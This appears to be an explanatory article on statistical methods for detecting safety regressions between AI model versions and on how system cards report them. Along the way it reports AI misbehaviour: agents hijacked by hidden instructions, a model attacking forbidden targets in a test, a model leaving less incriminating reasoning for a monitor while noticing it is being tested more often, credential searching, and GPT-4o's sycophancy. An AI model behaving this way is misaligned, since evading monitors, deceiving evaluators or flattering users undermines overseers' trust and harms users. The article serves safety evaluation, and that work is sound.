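The usual error rates, a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing a real change, suit announcements of improvement better than safety decisions. A false alarm about a harmful regression may add a week of testing, while a missed regression harms users until somebody notices. The non-inferiority test reverses the rates. It limits to 5% the chance of approving a version that is worse by the margin, and accepts a 20% chance of holding back one that is equally safe. Lowering the 5% limit to 1% raises the number of prompts needed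 from 4,950 to about 8,030.

### Raising the failure rate under test

Most developers can't collect tens of thousands of verdicts for every kind of harm, so they look for ways to make failures more common in their tests, but each of these also changes what the result means.

Using harder prompts reduces the number needed the most. If the versions fail on 10% and 5% of the prompts in a difficult set, about 440 prompts are enough to detect the difference. The conclusion then applies to difficult prompts, and both the failure rates and the ratio between them may be different in ordinary use. In a deliberately extreme test, the Astra card reports that GPT-5.6 Sol attacked forbidden targets in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. In simulated office work under the default user instructions, the rate of unintended outcomes fell less steeply, from 8.0% to 3.0%. AISI's two results in the table above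 are for the same model, but they differ by a factor of 30 because the stated rules changed.

The way the developer finds hard prompts also affects the comparison. If they keep the prompts on which the old version failed, that version has to answer them again, as it does on a trimmed benchmark. Even then, the prompts will tend to exploit its particular weaknesses. For Astra's jailbreak tests, in which attackers try to get a model to act against its safety training, OpenAI used prompts designed to defeat earlier models and says that those models' lower scores are therefore expected. The comparison would be fairer if the developer spent the same effort attacking each version.

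A developer who wants to compare versions on ordinary traffic can sample risky prompts more heavily and correct for it afterwards. Suppose an automatic filter flags 5% of traffic, and the flagged prompts account for 80% of each version's failures. The developer tests about 1,150 flagged prompts and 2,600 others, then weights the average difference between versions in each group by 5% and 95% respectively. This detects a fall in the overall failure rate from 0.5% to 0.25% as reliably as 9,400 random prompts would.

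With repeated sampling, a prompt counts as failed if any of several answers is harmful. If every prompt has the same failure rate, 15 answers per prompt raise the rates from 0.5% and 0.25% to about 7.2% and 3.7%. The comparison then needs about 640 prompts instead of 9,400, but each version must give 9,650 answers, so the developer saves no computing. Repetition doesn't help if a version fails every time on a few prompts and never on the rest. It also changes what is measured to whether a persistent user would get a harmful answer within 15 tries, which is the right measure for attackers. The security company Gray Swan used it to test whether hidden instructions could hijack an agent, and estimated a success rate over 15 attempts of 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against Astra.

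Grading failures by severity lets a comparison use minor failures, which are far more common than serious ones. OpenAI had both models continue the same 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and an automatic monitor graded their behaviour from 0 to 4. Grade 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

| Grade | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra | Tasks needed to detect the difference |
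|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% | about 640 |
| 3 | 0.135% | 0.063% | about 30,000 |

(The last column assumes that failures are unrelated to one another.) Counting minor failures could thus have shown within a few hundred tasks that Astra behaved better. However, minor failures are evidence about serious ones only if the two kinds rise and fall together. Here both fell, minor ones by 30% and serious ones by 53%. But flags for searching for credentials became more common, so a developer should also look at each kind of behaviour separately.

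### Failures that both versions share

A paired test ignores prompts on which both versions fail, because they are ties. If the running example's 1,000 prompts had been harmful requests, both versions would have given harmful answers to the 300 that neither handled correctly. The new version would be significantly better than the old one but would still fail on 38% of requests.

Tango's statistic likewise uses only the wins, the losses and the total. Ten wins and ten losses on 10,000 prompts give the same Z whether the versions share 5 failures or 500, although each version's failure rate is 0.15% in the first case and 5.1% in the second. A developer should therefore report shared failures as a separate count and set a maximum failure rate for the new version, in addition to the margin. People should also read the shared failures, because problems that neither version has solved could otherwise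 go unnoticed through years of comparisons between successive versions.

### Stopping early for harm only

A safety comparison can stop early to reject a new version if it is clearly more harmful, but should use the full sample before accepting it. A version that looks safe after a few hundred prompts may not yet have been tested on the prompts where it fails.

For example, a developer running the non-inferiority test with 4,950 prompts could also keep an e-process that bets on losses, with a stake of 25%. This stake matches the margin because, if 2% of pairs are decided, a version that is 0.5 points worse loses 62.5% of them and wins 37.5%, a difference of 25 points. If the e-process reaches 20, the developer rejects the version. Otherwise, the comparison runs to the end and the developer uses Tango's test to decide.

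| True difference | Chance of stopping early | Average number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 3% | about 4,900 |
| 0.5 points worse | about 64% | about 3,600 |
| 1 point worse | nearly 100% | about 1,650 |

The design uses two thirds fewer prompts when a version is 1 point worse, but saves almost none when it is harmless. It limits two error rates separately. The threshold of 20 limits the chance of stopping an equally safe version to 5%, and the final test limits the chance of accepting a version that is 0.5 points worse to about 5%. Checking for harm before the final test cannot increase the second risk, because these checks can reject a version but never accept one. They also reduce the power to accept an equally safe version by less than half a point, since most runs that stop early would have failed anyway.

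For the same reason, the developer may stop the test manually after a single appalling answer without making a false approval more likely. Repairing the version and testing it again does increase that risk, as repeated attempts at a change do in Stockfish's tests. The developer should therefore limit the number of attempts or use a stricter significance level, and use new prompts each time.

These savings are calculated on the assumption that prompts are unrelated, verdicts are reliable and 2% of pairs are decided. Researchers have demonstrated savings only with chess engines, robots and ordinary benchmarks, where decided pairs are far more common. In a live trial, stopping early for harm also means that fewer users receive harmful answers.

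### How system cards report regressions

Recent system cards compare versions in varying detail, from exact counts on tens of thousands of shared tasks to a single sentence saying that two versions are about equal. One of the best-documented comparisons is on coding tasks, where GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 flags at grade 3 and Astra received 34. OpenAI summarises this as "53% fewer", but readers can also use the counts to test whether the difference is statistically significant. If no task was flagged for both models, there are 107 decided pairs and z is 3.8. If some tasks were flagged for both, the evidence is stronger. The 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 30% to 69%, provided the tasks are unrelated.

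Sampling error is probably not the main uncertainty in that result. The monitor judged behaviour by reading each model's written reasoning, and the same card reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in that reasoning. Some of the fall in flags could therefore be due to the monitor missing more of Astra's failures. Astra also showed awareness of being tested more often than Sol did, on 9.6% of the tasks compared with 2.8%. When OpenAI left out tasks where either model showed this awareness, the reduction was still about 57%. That is reassuring, but the check only covers awareness that the models put into words.

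These coding tasks are an example of *deployment simulation*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, argue that most safety tests reveal little about how often a model will misbehave in use, because they cover too little, are unrepresentative and are easy for models to recognise as tests. Their method has the new model write the next reply in real conversations with an earlier model. According to the news site The Decoder, it correctly predicted whether error rates would rise or fall 92% of the time.

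OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applies the method to ChatGPT conversations and counts a rate as changed if a two-sided Fisher's exact test is significant at the 10% level, with no correction for the number of categories. It reports two changes, a rise in disallowed sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and a fall in disallowed replies about mental health from 0.03% to 0.02%. Detecting the rise with 80% power at the 10% level takes about 185,000 conversations per model if the failures are unrelated.

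The 10% level makes it easier to catch a regression, which is sensible when a flag leads only to a closer look. But with ten independent categories and no real changes, there would be at least one false alarm about 65% of the time, so one flagged category is a weak reason to block a release. Fisher's test treats the two sets of replies as independent even when they continue the same conversations, though this probably matters little for such rare failures. OpenAI says that allowing for the pairing hardly changed the results in a related check of the method's accuracy.

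The same card's results on difficult prompts are harder to interpret. The share of acceptable answers about gore fell from 80.0% for GPT-5.5 to 70.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. All seven models' scores fit a set of 65 prompts, which would mean 13 failures for GPT-5.5 and 19 for Sol. The exact p-value is 0.03 if Sol failed on the same 13 prompts and six new ones, but 0.18 if it fixed four failures and added ten. OpenAI singles out gore as the exception to otherwise similar results, but judging the evidence requires knowing how many failures Sol fixed and how many it added.

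Other cards mostly describe regressions in words. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports regressions in sexual content and self-harm, and says that those in graphic violence and violent illicit behaviour have "low statistical significance". The self-harm regression did not reappear in an online experiment with users, and OpenAI said it would investigate the discrepancy. Difficult conversations may be too rare in ordinary traffic for the change to show, or the experiment may have been too small. OpenAI also used the phrase "low statistical significance" for minor regressions in image tests of GPT-5.5 Instant. In a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes the model's behaviour over several turns as "in line with" that of Opus 4.8.

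Miller, writing at Anthropic in 2024, recommended that technical reports include the paired differences between models, their standard errors and the correlation between scores. Some cards now give intervals, such as the Astra card's 95% intervals for its tests against a fixed set of jailbreaks. For a claim that nothing has become worse, the most useful addition would be a margin and the upper end of the interval for each kind of harm, as in "no more than 0.3 points worse".

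### A harm that the measurements missed

All these methods depend on someone measuring the harm. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April and began to reverse it three days later.

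OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. The automatic evaluations generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives it to some users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive signals from users and launched, a decision it later called wrong.

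A larger A/B test would not have helped. The test measured whether users liked the answers, using signals such as thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, and people often like agreeable answers. The update was also trained with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, which OpenAI believes weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. The sycophancy was part of why the new version scored well, so testing it on ten times as many users would have narrowed the interval around its lead and made the case for launching look stronger.

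A direct test for sycophancy might have needed few prompts, since the behaviour was not rare once people looked for it. If the share of sycophantic answers had risen from 10% to 20%, about 200 prompts would have been enough to detect the change with 80% power. These rates are invented, because OpenAI's account gives none. OpenAI's staff recognised the problem within two days of the full rollout by monitoring early use and feedback.

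OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy to its release evaluations and planning a trial phase for volunteers before some launches. It also committed to blocking a release if indirect measurements or testers' judgment pointed to problems such as deception or unreliability, even when A/B tests look good. Under that rule, the expert testers' unease could have stopped the update even though nobody had quantified it.
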